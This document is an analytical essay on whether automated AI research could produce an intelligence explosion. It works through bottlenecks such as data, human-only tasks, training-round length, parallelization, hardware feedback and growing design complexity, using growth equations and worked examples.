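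Building training environments still takes scarce human skill. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes the head of a company that makes these environments for leading laboratories. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs experts in attacking AI systems, but few are available to hire. He warns that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

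Forethought expects two further difficulties once AI does most of the research. First, companies have so far improved data largely by extracting what people already know. To go beyond the best human work, AI will have to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual. Second, AI will invent techniques that are described at first in only a few papers, all written by AI. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. Because current models learn poorly from so little material, AI might be worse at using its own inventions than human ones.

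Forethought argues that these difficulties would slow an explosion without preventing it, because they make every step harder by roughly the same amount. If every step in the worked example took 50 per cent longer, the tenfold speed-up would take about 35 months instead of 23, but progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of an explosion. The argument fails if creating better data gets harder with each generation of AI. If each generation needed several times as much thought as the last to produce examples better than its own work, the effect would be like a higher β, which can stop acceleration.

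### Work that still needs people

The worked example starts from full automation. Before that point, the tasks that AI can't do limit the benefit of automating the rest. Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of parallel computers, gives the size of the limit. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, nine for programming and running tests and one for deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If AI does the programming and testing ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 weeks, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. Even if AI does that work instantly, the remaining week limits the speed-up to tenfold.

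*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies this reasoning to people working with AI. Some decisions in a project are new enough that the AI can't guess what its user wants. A better AI reduces the share of such decisions, but unless that share falls to zero, a project twice as long still takes about twice as much human effort. Automatic checks save time on reviewing results, but a check that rejects a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. Liang suggests that the paper's model is most likely to fail if AI learns to predict its user's decisions during a project.

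Amdahl's law assumes that more of one kind of work can't make up for less of another. Tadepalli has a more general formula, in which unlimited AI labour on a share p of the tasks can raise research output by at most a factor of:

1 / (1 − p)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. For example, a laboratory short of good judgement could test many more ideas instead, provided it has enough chips. At σ = 0, the formula gives the same tenfold limit for 90 per cent automation. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370-fold.

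The share of work that needs people will also change. If it falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

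Research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, may be in short supply. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is strong evidence that AI can learn some of what people call taste, but weaker evidence that it can choose a direction for years of work, because the results of such choices arrive slowly and there are few past examples to learn from.

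Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, told Transformer that AI would be particularly poor at finding new paradigms. He also argued that much of the knowledge in AI research exists only in people's heads, such as how to run an enormous computing cluster or coordinate dozens of research projects. Recording experts at work might capture some of it, but he expects the first attempts to fail and the delays to add up to several years. His argument is strongest for the period before full automation. Once AI can do all the research, it can gain experience of its own, though some of that experience will come only as fast as real projects produce results.

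### Acceleration on narrow skills only

The feedback loop needs only the skills that AI research uses, and many of these are easy to practise because a computer can check the results. Other skills could therefore lag behind. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, but adds 30 per cent less to AI's ability in law, management or medicine. Progress in those fields would then slow while AI research kept accelerating.

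Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could bring rapid advances in software and mathematics alongside slow progress in messier fields. They add that a narrow acceleration could become broad if an AI that is good only at research discovered a method of learning new skills from a few examples.

Forethought expects something like this to happen. It argues that a learning method can work in many fields, even though a trained model often fails outside the tasks it practised. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero worked for both. An AI company could develop a better learning method on digital tasks and then apply it to recordings of other jobs. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide more than 300 years of experience. Forethought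 guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

Sceptics reply that practice in the physical world is much slower. AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades because developers have to test each version safely on real roads before they can learn from it.

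## Allow for the time each round of improvement takes

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips, data and AI researchers has to wait for its next model to finish training. The growth equation leaves out this wait because it treats improvement as continuous, so every gain in efficiency immediately produces more research. In practice, improvements arrive in rounds, and the length of a round, called the generation time, limits how much the process can speed up.

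An early model of shrinking rounds comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, whose estimates put the first self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how the model works. Suppose AI takes over the research that keeps computing speed doubling, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now run on chips that are twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. The total time is:

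2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed is infinite. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that this doesn't require chips to double in speed each generation. If speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth 400 times, the total time is still only about 3.3 years. If speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth is ten times as fast and the twentieth twenty times, the total time has no limit.

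Rising difficulty makes little difference to Solomonoff's result. With the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for Moore's law, each doubling takes about 15 per cent more research than the last, so speed becomes infinite after 4.7 years instead of 4. A minimum production time matters much more. If a new generation of chips always takes at least a year to develop and manufacture, speed ends up doubling once a year and never becomes infinite.

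### Why short rounds matter more than large gains

Ord turns this observation into a general theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ be the amounts they add to capability, A. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- ΣTₙ is finite: all the rounds together, however many there are, take a limited time.
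- ΣΔAₙ is infinite: the gains add up to more than any fixed amount.

If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the total gain is limited, A can't rise by more than that limit, even after infinitely many rounds. But if the total time is finite and the total gain is unlimited, infinitely many rounds finish within that time, and A passes every level.

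Rounds of a fixed length never produce singular growth, however much each one adds. If A follows the equation dA/dt = A², with time in months, and starts at 1, it reaches infinity after one month. If the same process runs in month-long rounds, each adding the square of the current value, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. A still grows faster than exponentially, but it is finite on every date.

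Ord gives an example on each side of the threshold. In the first, the rounds last 1 month, ½ a month, ⅓ of a month and so on, and each multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, A becomes a number with 620 digits after four rounds, or about two months. But A never becomes infinite in finite time, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … months, grows without limit. In the second, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 months, only slightly shorter than 1/n months, and adds just 1/n to A. All the rounds together take about 101 months, so A reaches infinity then, even though it has risen by only about 70 after 50 months.

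Generation time, the length of each round of improvement, is easy to confuse with doubling time, the time efficiency takes to double. If every round takes three months and successive rounds multiply efficiency by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to about three weeks, while the generation time stays at three months. A falling doubling time is evidence of super-exponential growth, but not of growth towards infinity. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, and kept rising by ten points a month, capability would increase about 310-fold in the first year but never become infinite.

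In the usual growth equation, with constant λ and β, all super-exponential growth is also singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. Other equations allow super-exponential growth that never becomes infinite, even without separate rounds. For example, each AI researcher might become more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Growth would then follow dA/dt = A log A. Ord considers this kind of growth a narrow exception in continuous models, but the normal result when rounds have a minimum length.

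### The worked example with a minimum round

In the worked example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and efficiency reaches infinity after about 19 months. If each round brings one doubling and no round can take less than a month, the first six doublings still take just over 15 months. The seventh would have taken 27 days but now takes a month, and so does every doubling after it.

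Efficiency therefore ends up doubling every month. That is 4.5 times the starting pace, so progress never becomes ten times as fast, but efficiency still rises about 4,000-fold a year.

| Shortest possible round | Final pace compared with the start | Time until efficiency is 1,000 times higher | Time until it is a million times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | No limit | 18 months | 19 months |
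| One week | 20 times | 18 months | 20 months |
| One month | 4.5 times | 19 months | 29 months |
| Three months | 1.5 times | 32 months | 62 months |

By Ord's theorem, all three minimum times per round rule out infinite progress in a finite time. A one-week minimum hardly affects the forecast, but a three-month minimum removes most of the acceleration.

Assuming one doubling per round may be too strict, because researchers can make several discoveries while a model is training and include them all in the next one. Suppose the laboratory replaces its AI researchers every three months with a system that includes everything found so far, and discoveries otherwise follow the growth equation. The first round raises efficiency by 40 per cent, the tenth multiplies it by five and the thirteenth by more than fifty. Efficiency is over a thousand times higher than at the start after 30 months and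 over a million times higher after 39. Waiting for each new system still causes a substantial delay, but progress now keeps accelerating.

Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. Progress is exponential while humans do the research. It becomes super-exponential as AI shortens the rounds, then exponential again, at a much higher rate, once the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally it levels off as capability nears some ceiling. This sequence assumes each round improves the system by a constant factor. If the gains per round keep growing, as in the three-month example, growth stays super-exponential until something else stops it.

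### How long the real loops take

The loops through which AI can improve AI differ in how much they can achieve as well as in length.

| What AI improves | Length of a round | How it might get shorter | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold around a model | Seconds | It is already very short | The model itself doesn't change |
| Post-training | No reliable public figure | Smaller, more frequent upgrades | The abilities of the underlying model |
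| Pre-training, the main training run | Three months or more | More efficient training, faster chips | Steps that must happen in order |
| Chip design | Years, including manufacture | AI design tools | Production of the new chips |
| Chip factories and their machines | Years, or decades for a new way to print chips | Robots that build and run factories | Construction and physical testing |

A scaffold can go through thousands of rounds of improvement in a day, but Ord doubts that an AI could go far by rewriting the scaffold around an unchanged model. In terms of the theorem, the rounds are short enough, but the gains probably add up to a limited total. Chip factories can bring very large gains by producing better chips, but only after years.

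Most of the uncertainty about a software explosion concerns training. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow it. They mention that a company could get around the delay by continuing to upgrade one model through post-training instead of starting again, or by training more efficiently so that it reaches a given level of capability sooner.

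Forethought suggests that companies could use efficiency gains to make training runs progressively shorter. If efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. If it splits every doubling evenly between the two, each run uses about 1.4 times as much effective compute as the last and takes 71 per cent as long. If the first run takes three months, the next three take 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and even an endless series would take only about ten months in total. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum well before then, and points out that Forethought doesn't claim the series could continue forever.

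Companies have so far tended to lengthen their training runs instead. Emberson and Edelman, in a 2025 analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, expected this to stop by around 2027. Long runs don't necessarily mean that short ones are impractical, because a company that depends on human researchers has less to gain from a quick result. If a finished model could immediately do the work of millions of researchers, the company would gain far more by finishing it sooner.

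Frequent releases don't necessarily mean short rounds either. A company could start a three-month training run every month and so finish a model every month. But a discovery that needs a new run would still take at least three months to reach the AI researchers, and the overlapping runs would have to share the company's chips.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

Adding more researchers can't speed up some research. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) points out that Amdahl's law applies here too, so steps that must happen one after another limit how much time parallel work can save. If an experiment needs 30 days of such steps, a million more chips of the same speed can run a million more experiments, but the first result still takes 30 days.

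*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) includes this limit in a growth model. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of goods, a second team that writes the same paper adds no knowledge. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once.

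Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". His examples include Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. In his model, either the amount of research labour or the ability to use it in parallel limits progress, whichever is scarcer. He thinks that labour has usually been scarcer, but that automation could reverse this by enlarging the research workforce very quickly.

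The effect of a ceiling on useful parallel work depends on how fast the ceiling rises. In the worked example with λ at 1, the number of AI researchers doubles with each doubling of efficiency, and each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, it makes no difference. If the workforce has already reached the ceiling, and the ceiling rises by only 80 per cent with each doubling of efficiency, each doubling takes about 92 per cent as long as the last, so progress still accelerates, but less. If the ceiling rises by 65 per cent, every doubling takes about the same time. If it rises by less than that, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though r is still 1.39.

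An r above 1 is therefore not enough for an explosion in Trammell's model, although an r below 1 still rules one out when other inputs are fixed. He describes two problems that could keep the ceiling low. The first is that experiments contain steps that must happen in order, and only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten them. The second is that researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results. AI should be much better at this than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, after which only further research could raise the ceiling.

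AI could also speed up research without more researchers if each copy became more intelligent or a company made its copies think more differently from one another. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of current models share the same biases, but he expects developers to be able to make copies more varied than a human team.

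Nobody yet knows at what point adding more AI agents stops speeding up AI research. Trammell proposes testing this by giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that point can rise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts that a growing AI workforce will eventually run out of parallel work and have to wait for experiments. But it argues that a huge increase in thinking could still bring dramatic progress in fields that depend on physical experiments.

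### When slower loops add to the software loop

Better software can also help design chips, and better chips make software research faster. Revenue from AI products pays for more chips and more research. These loops are slower than the software loop, but they can keep progress accelerating when software alone would not.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as an innovation network, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

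A network of two sectors, software and hardware, illustrates the condition. Suppose 1 per cent better software raises the amount of software progress per month by 0.8 per cent and hardware progress by 0.3 per cent, while 1 per cent better hardware raises hardware progress by 0.6 per cent and software progress by 0.4 per cent. Neither sector can sustain acceleration alone, because software falls short of the threshold of 1 by 0.2 and hardware by 0.4. But because each also speeds up the other, growth is explosive if the product of the two cross-effects is greater than the product of the two shortfalls. In this example it is explosive, since the cross-effects multiply to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the shortfalls to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

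For larger networks, Cunningham and colleagues put all the elasticities in a matrix, M, and state the condition as ρ(M) > 1, where ρ(M) is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself, and is about 1.06 in the two-sector example.

This condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. That is much longer than the 19 months in the worked example, but growth in this model doesn't have to come from software alone. By Ord's theorem, growth couldn't become infinite if each round of improvement took some minimum time. The six years are more useful as a rough estimate of when growth would become extremely fast.

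Hardware matters most if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose r is 0.7 and λ is 1. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35 per cent longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips doubles every seven months. If a company's chips grew at that rate and nothing else were scarce, the company could run enough additional AI researchers for efficiency to settle into doubling every three months. That is faster than the initial 4.5 months, even though r is below 1. If AI also sped up chip production, software progress would speed up with it.

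If r is well above 1, new chip factories contribute much less to the early stages. In the worked example, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 18 months, before a factory that takes several years to build could produce anything. Chips from existing factories would still arrive during that time.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop also operates within a single company, which can use its revenue to buy more chips and data without waiting for the whole economy to grow. AI companies can even spend the money before they earn it, because investors currently finance much of their spending. But extra money shortens this loop only if manufacturers can produce more chips.

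### What this means for someone worried about speed

Ord's theorem is a strong argument against forecasts of literally infinite growth, but hardly anyone who uses such equations expects that. It is much less reassuring about the stages of an explosion that would matter to people. In the worked example, a one-month minimum delays a thousandfold gain in efficiency by only about a month and a half. Ord's own example of growth that never becomes infinite reaches a 620-digit number in two months. Physical limits would stop either kind of growth long before the mathematical difference between them became visible.

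The theorem also matters less in practice when rounds are very short. Ord compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, but a listener may hear a continuous rise. An AI company that makes thousands of small software improvements a day might likewise progress almost continuously. The rounds would become noticeable only when further progress required a new training run or new chips.

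Long rounds are a better reason to expect slower progress, particularly if each one brings only a limited gain. With a three-month minimum and one doubling per round, efficiency would still rise sixteenfold a year. That would give governments and safety teams much more time than the original calculation, but not much by ordinary standards. If the gain per round kept growing, long rounds could even make the changes harder to manage, because each new system would be a larger jump from the last.

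Ord wants regulators to consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the post-training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. Regulators can't get this information from benchmark trends, because a doubling time can fall while rounds stay the same length. Ord also mentions limits on how much capability may increase each month. A rule that only set a minimum time between models would be weaker, because a company could still make a fiftyfold improvement in a single round.

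## Ask whether more complex systems improve more slowly

Short rounds of improvement speed up progress only if each round leaves the system about as easy to improve as before. But new parts can interfere with old ones, so a more capable AI could be harder to improve, even if researchers still have plenty of ideas.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made this kind of argument in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the 21st century to bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the time. Allen and Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows research on intelligence. They wrote that understanding the structure of the brain "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

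AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought the necessary understanding was unlikely by 2045, and that even a complete map of the brain would not provide it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats the example of a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate from a full diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

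AI developers have since come a long way by building systems from scratch, without a detailed theory of the brain. Slow progress in neuroscience therefore need not slow AI. But AI systems could themselves become harder to understand and change as they grow more complex, which could slow their improvement.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He had already answered a similar point about complexity in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*. He argued there that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but only about 23 million without repetition, which is less than Microsoft Word. It can still produce a brain with 100 trillion connections because it specifies processes that start from randomness and then organise themselves.

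This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the brain's intricacy that its design must be long, but it doesn't show that a short design is easy to improve. A change to one gene can affect many organs, helping some and harming others. The speed of improvement depends on how many things a single change affects.

### A model of linked parts

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, turned this idea into a simple model, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2011. A technology consists of parts, each with a cost, and changing one part also changes the costs of the parts that depend on it. The design complexity, d, is the number of parts that change together, including the one the designer set out to change. Improvement is trial and error:

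1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts that depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new versions if their combined cost is lower than before. Otherwise keep the old ones.

Suppose a technology has a single part, and each random redesign is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a redesign has a probability c of being cheaper, and a successful one halves the cost on average. The average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), so it falls to a half after one attempt, a quarter after three and an eighth after seven. Each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before.

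With three linked parts, a redesign succeeds only if the three new costs add up to less than the old total. The probability of success is 1 in 6 when the old total is 1, 1 in 48 when it is 0.5, and 1 in 384 when it is 0.25. Each halving of the total makes success eight times rarer, and a successful redesign cuts the cost by only a quarter on average.

In general, the probability of success is proportional to c^d and the average saving is proportional to c. Multiplying them gives the rate at which cost falls:

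dc/dt ∝ −c^(d+1)

The solution is that, after enough attempts, cost is proportional to t^(−1/d). The exponent 1/d is the rate of improvement, and it shrinks as more parts depend on one another.

| Parts that change together | Total attempts needed to halve the cost | Total attempts needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
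| 3 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 5 | 32 times as many | 100,000 times as many |

The total number of parts doesn't affect the exponent. A machine with a million independent parts improves more slowly at first than a machine with ten, but in the long run each halving of either machine's cost takes the same multiple of past effort.

Parts can also differ in how hard they are to improve individually. McNerney and colleagues measure this difficulty with a number, γ, which was 1 in the examples above. The full exponent is 1/(γd).

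The model turns out to be a version of the growth equation. If efficiency, A, is 1 divided by cost, and the number of attempts per month is proportional to the number of researchers, L, then:

dA/dt ∝ L × A^(1−γd)

So λ is 1, β is γd, and r is 1/(γd). The β of 0.72 in the worked example therefore already includes some design complexity. A forecaster who takes r from history and then subtracts more for complexity in general counts it twice. Complexity changes the forecast only if it increases as systems improve.

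Suppose more complex systems do improve more slowly, and β rises by 5 per cent with each doubling of efficiency. With λ at 1, progress in the worked example would speed up for about 21 months, reach 2.2 times its starting pace, and then slow down. If β stayed constant, progress would reach ten times its starting pace after 23 months. The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the example shows that a small, steady increase in complexity can end an acceleration.

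The parts of a real design improve at different rates, and the slowest matters most. A part can improve whenever someone redesigns it or anything that affects it, so its pace depends on the easiest of those redesigns. The part whose easiest redesign is harder than any other part's improves slowest and eventually accounts for most of the cost. In one simulated design of seven parts, four were equally slow to improve, and total cost fell fairly steadily. In another, one part was much harder to improve than the rest, and cost stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops.

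### How well the model fits

Across many industries, cost falls by about 20 per cent each time total production doubles. The model gives almost exactly that figure if γd is 3. This is weak support for the model, because McNerney and colleagues have no independent measurement of γ. Three linked parts of ordinary difficulty would fit the figure as well as one very difficult part.

A real test has to compare technologies that differ in complexity. Engineers can map the links between a product's parts by interviewing its designers, but Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, found such a map for only one technology whose rate of improvement they knew. So they took the 100 most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies and counted six words or word stems that usually indicate problems between parts, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome".

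The technologies improved by between 3 and 65 per cent a year. Those whose patents used the words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random selections of about half the technologies.

A correlation of 0.56 accounts for roughly 31 per cent of the variation, and a word count is a crude measure of complexity. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because inventors in a field that is progressing slowly may write more about failures and disadvantages, whatever the cause of the slow progress. Still, the result gives the model some empirical support.

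Computer chips illustrate why the number of parts is a poor guide to how fast a technology improves. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reports that chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines, although they have far more components. It describes the engineer Daniel Whitney's explanation that chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the components from one another. In his account, engines and similar machines handle a lot of power, which causes heat, vibration and other side effects, and limits on weight force designers to give one part several jobs.

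### Why modular design weakens the brake

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had explained the advantage of isolating parts decades earlier. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One builds each watch in a single sequence and has to start again whenever the telephone rings. The other makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption as each part is added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

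Simon's other example is closer to research. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who has to get all ten right at once needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 attempts, even though the safe has just as many dials.

Few real systems divide so cleanly into independent parts. Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" if its subsystems behave almost independently in the short run and affect each other only in an aggregate way in the long run. His example is a well-insulated building divided into rooms, with thin partitions inside each room. Temperatures even out within a room in hours but across the building in days, so after the first few hours one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperatures.

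Engineers do something similar when they divide software into modules with fixed interfaces. If a module accepts the same inputs and produces the same kind of output, its author can rewrite the inside without changing anything else. In the model, this reduces d. If a cluster of three linked parts is split into three independent ones, cutting costs to a tenth takes 10 times as many attempts in total, instead of 1,000 times as many.

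Reorganising a tangled system is slow, tedious work, and companies often put it off because engineers are expensive. Cheap AI labour could make it worthwhile. Complexity might then fall as AI improves, whereas it would have to rise to slow improvement down. But dividing a system into modules can limit its performance, because the best performance sometimes comes from designing several parts together.

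### Code, weights and the organisation

Whether an AI system is complex in the relevant sense depends on what the researchers are changing.

A few hundred lines of code can train a small language model, and many improvements change only one part of that code, such as the rule for updating the model after each batch of text. The code for the largest models is much longer because it has to handle data and coordinate thousands of chips, but engineers can divide most of it into modules. Training code resembles the genome in Kurzweil's example because it is a short set of instructions that produces something enormous.

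Training produces billions of learned weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and nearly all of them interact. If researchers changed weights at random and kept the changes that helped, d would be in the billions, the exponent would be practically zero, and training would be hopeless. Training works because it uses calculus to work out which way to adjust every weight to reduce the model's errors, then adjusts them all together. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than their model predicts, and the training of neural networks is an extreme case.

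Skills are still entangled in a model's weights, so it is hard to change one without affecting others. For example, more training in mathematics can make a model worse at something else. But companies can train a new model from scratch, so the next generation doesn't have to inherit the old model's entanglement. The code, data and training recipe do carry over, and complexity can build up in them.

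The scaffold around a model adds further interactions. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, points out that a weakness may come from the model, the scaffold or the way they interact, which makes it hard to know what to change. Repeated modifications can also interfere with one another and undo earlier gains.

The research organisation is complex too. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may need to coordinate, and a team of 100 has 4,950. In 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert applied the complexity brake to AI development as a whole in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He argues that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, but that few people could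 think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Disputes over who gets the chips would also remain, because people still decide how to spend billions of dollars.

Lambert argues that AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together and improve many measures without worsening others. He estimates that the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance accounts for over 90 per cent of the challenge in post-training.

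That figure is his judgement, and it doesn't necessarily imply small benefits, since a small gain in reliability can make much longer tasks possible. Lambert also quotes evidence that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. But the total number of American patents has continued to grow exponentially, and we would expect patents per person to decline if ideas get harder to find, whether or not complexity is the cause.

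The frictions he describes apply most to research that people direct. They are weaker reasons to expect a slowdown after full automation, when AI would also choose the tasks. Anthropic's recent doubling of its pace doesn't refute his view, because he expected rapid progress in 2026 and a slowdown only later.

### Can a mind understand itself?

According to an older argument, no mind can fully understand something as complex as itself. A description of every connection in a brain would take up at least as much memory as the brain has, leaving no room to think about it. If that is right, an AI could never understand its own design well enough to improve it.

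The argument sets too high a standard for understanding. Engineers understand a chip with billions of transistors because it repeats a small number of circuits. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), H. A. Simon argued that complex systems often have simple descriptions because they contain so much repetition. He also warned that a complex system without a hierarchy of parts might be beyond our memory and ability to calculate. A neural network's weights may partly lack such a hierarchy. But an AI doesn't have to hold its whole design in mind at once, because it can write things down, use other programs, and divide the work among many copies.

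Improvement may not require much understanding. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied to Allen that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Copying a system is easier than improving it, so this answers only part of the objection. Evolution is a better example because it improved brains without understanding anything. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works in a partly similar way. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), it proposes and evaluates changes to algorithms, including those used to train the language model it runs on.

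The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, has the strictest standard for changing itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove this about a change to a large language model, so developers test each change and keep it if the results look good.

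Understanding a system still helps, because it reduces the number of things to try. A developer who knows why a model fails can go straight to a likely remedy instead of relying on tests to find one.

### The rising cost of testing

Tests get more expensive as systems improve, partly because small gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many test questions, so if gains shrink from 2 points to half a point, each comparison needs about sixteen times as many.

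Rare failures also take a lot of testing to rule out. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Reaching the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 failure-free trials. As models take on longer tasks, each trial also takes longer.

Changes can also interact. Ten changes to a training recipe form 45 pairs, any of which might work badly together, and 1,024 possible combinations. With 20 changes, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Researchers can't test them all, so they rely on judgement, or add changes one at a time and risk missing those that help only in combination.

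Liu and colleagues warn that a weak test, one that doesn't match the real goal, can also lead a self-improving system steadily in the wrong direction, with errors accumulating from one round to the next.

Burtsev's model accounts for these losses by including the share of AI's potential contribution that passes evaluation and reaches the next system. Suppose the potential feedback is 1.5 times as strong as the rising difficulty of research. If 80 per cent of it reaches the next system, the ratio of feedback to difficulty is 1.2 and gains build on each other. If only 60 per cent does, because reviewers can't keep up or the AI's work fails its tests, the ratio falls to 0.9 and the gains fade.

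AI can do much of the testing, and separate tests can run at the same time. Testing therefore slows progress only if the resources it requires grow faster than the supply of AI labour and compute. This is most likely when the results must come from people or from long use, and least likely when a program can check them in seconds.

### What the brake would look like in data

To find out whether AI systems get harder to improve as they grow more complex, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes testing whether a new system can make a comparable improvement with less work than its predecessor needed. This is a better test than a benchmark curve, because a growing workforce can keep the curve rising even when each improvement takes more work.

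The simplest plot shows efficiency against total research to date, both on logarithmic scales. If difficulty rises at a constant rate, the points lie on a straight line with slope r. With r at 1.39, as in the worked example, ten times as much total research makes software about 25 times as efficient. If difficulty rose at an increasing rate, the line would bend downwards, and the next tenfold increase in research might bring only a fivefold gain. A short flat stretch would be weak evidence of such a bend, because the uneven designs in McNerney's simulations also stall before sudden improvements.

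A downward bend could also mean that compute is scarce or that the best ideas are gone. Complexity would leave more particular traces:

- More changes work alone but fail when researchers combine them.
- A typical improvement requires changes to more parts of the system.
- Testing and repairs take a growing share of the research budget.
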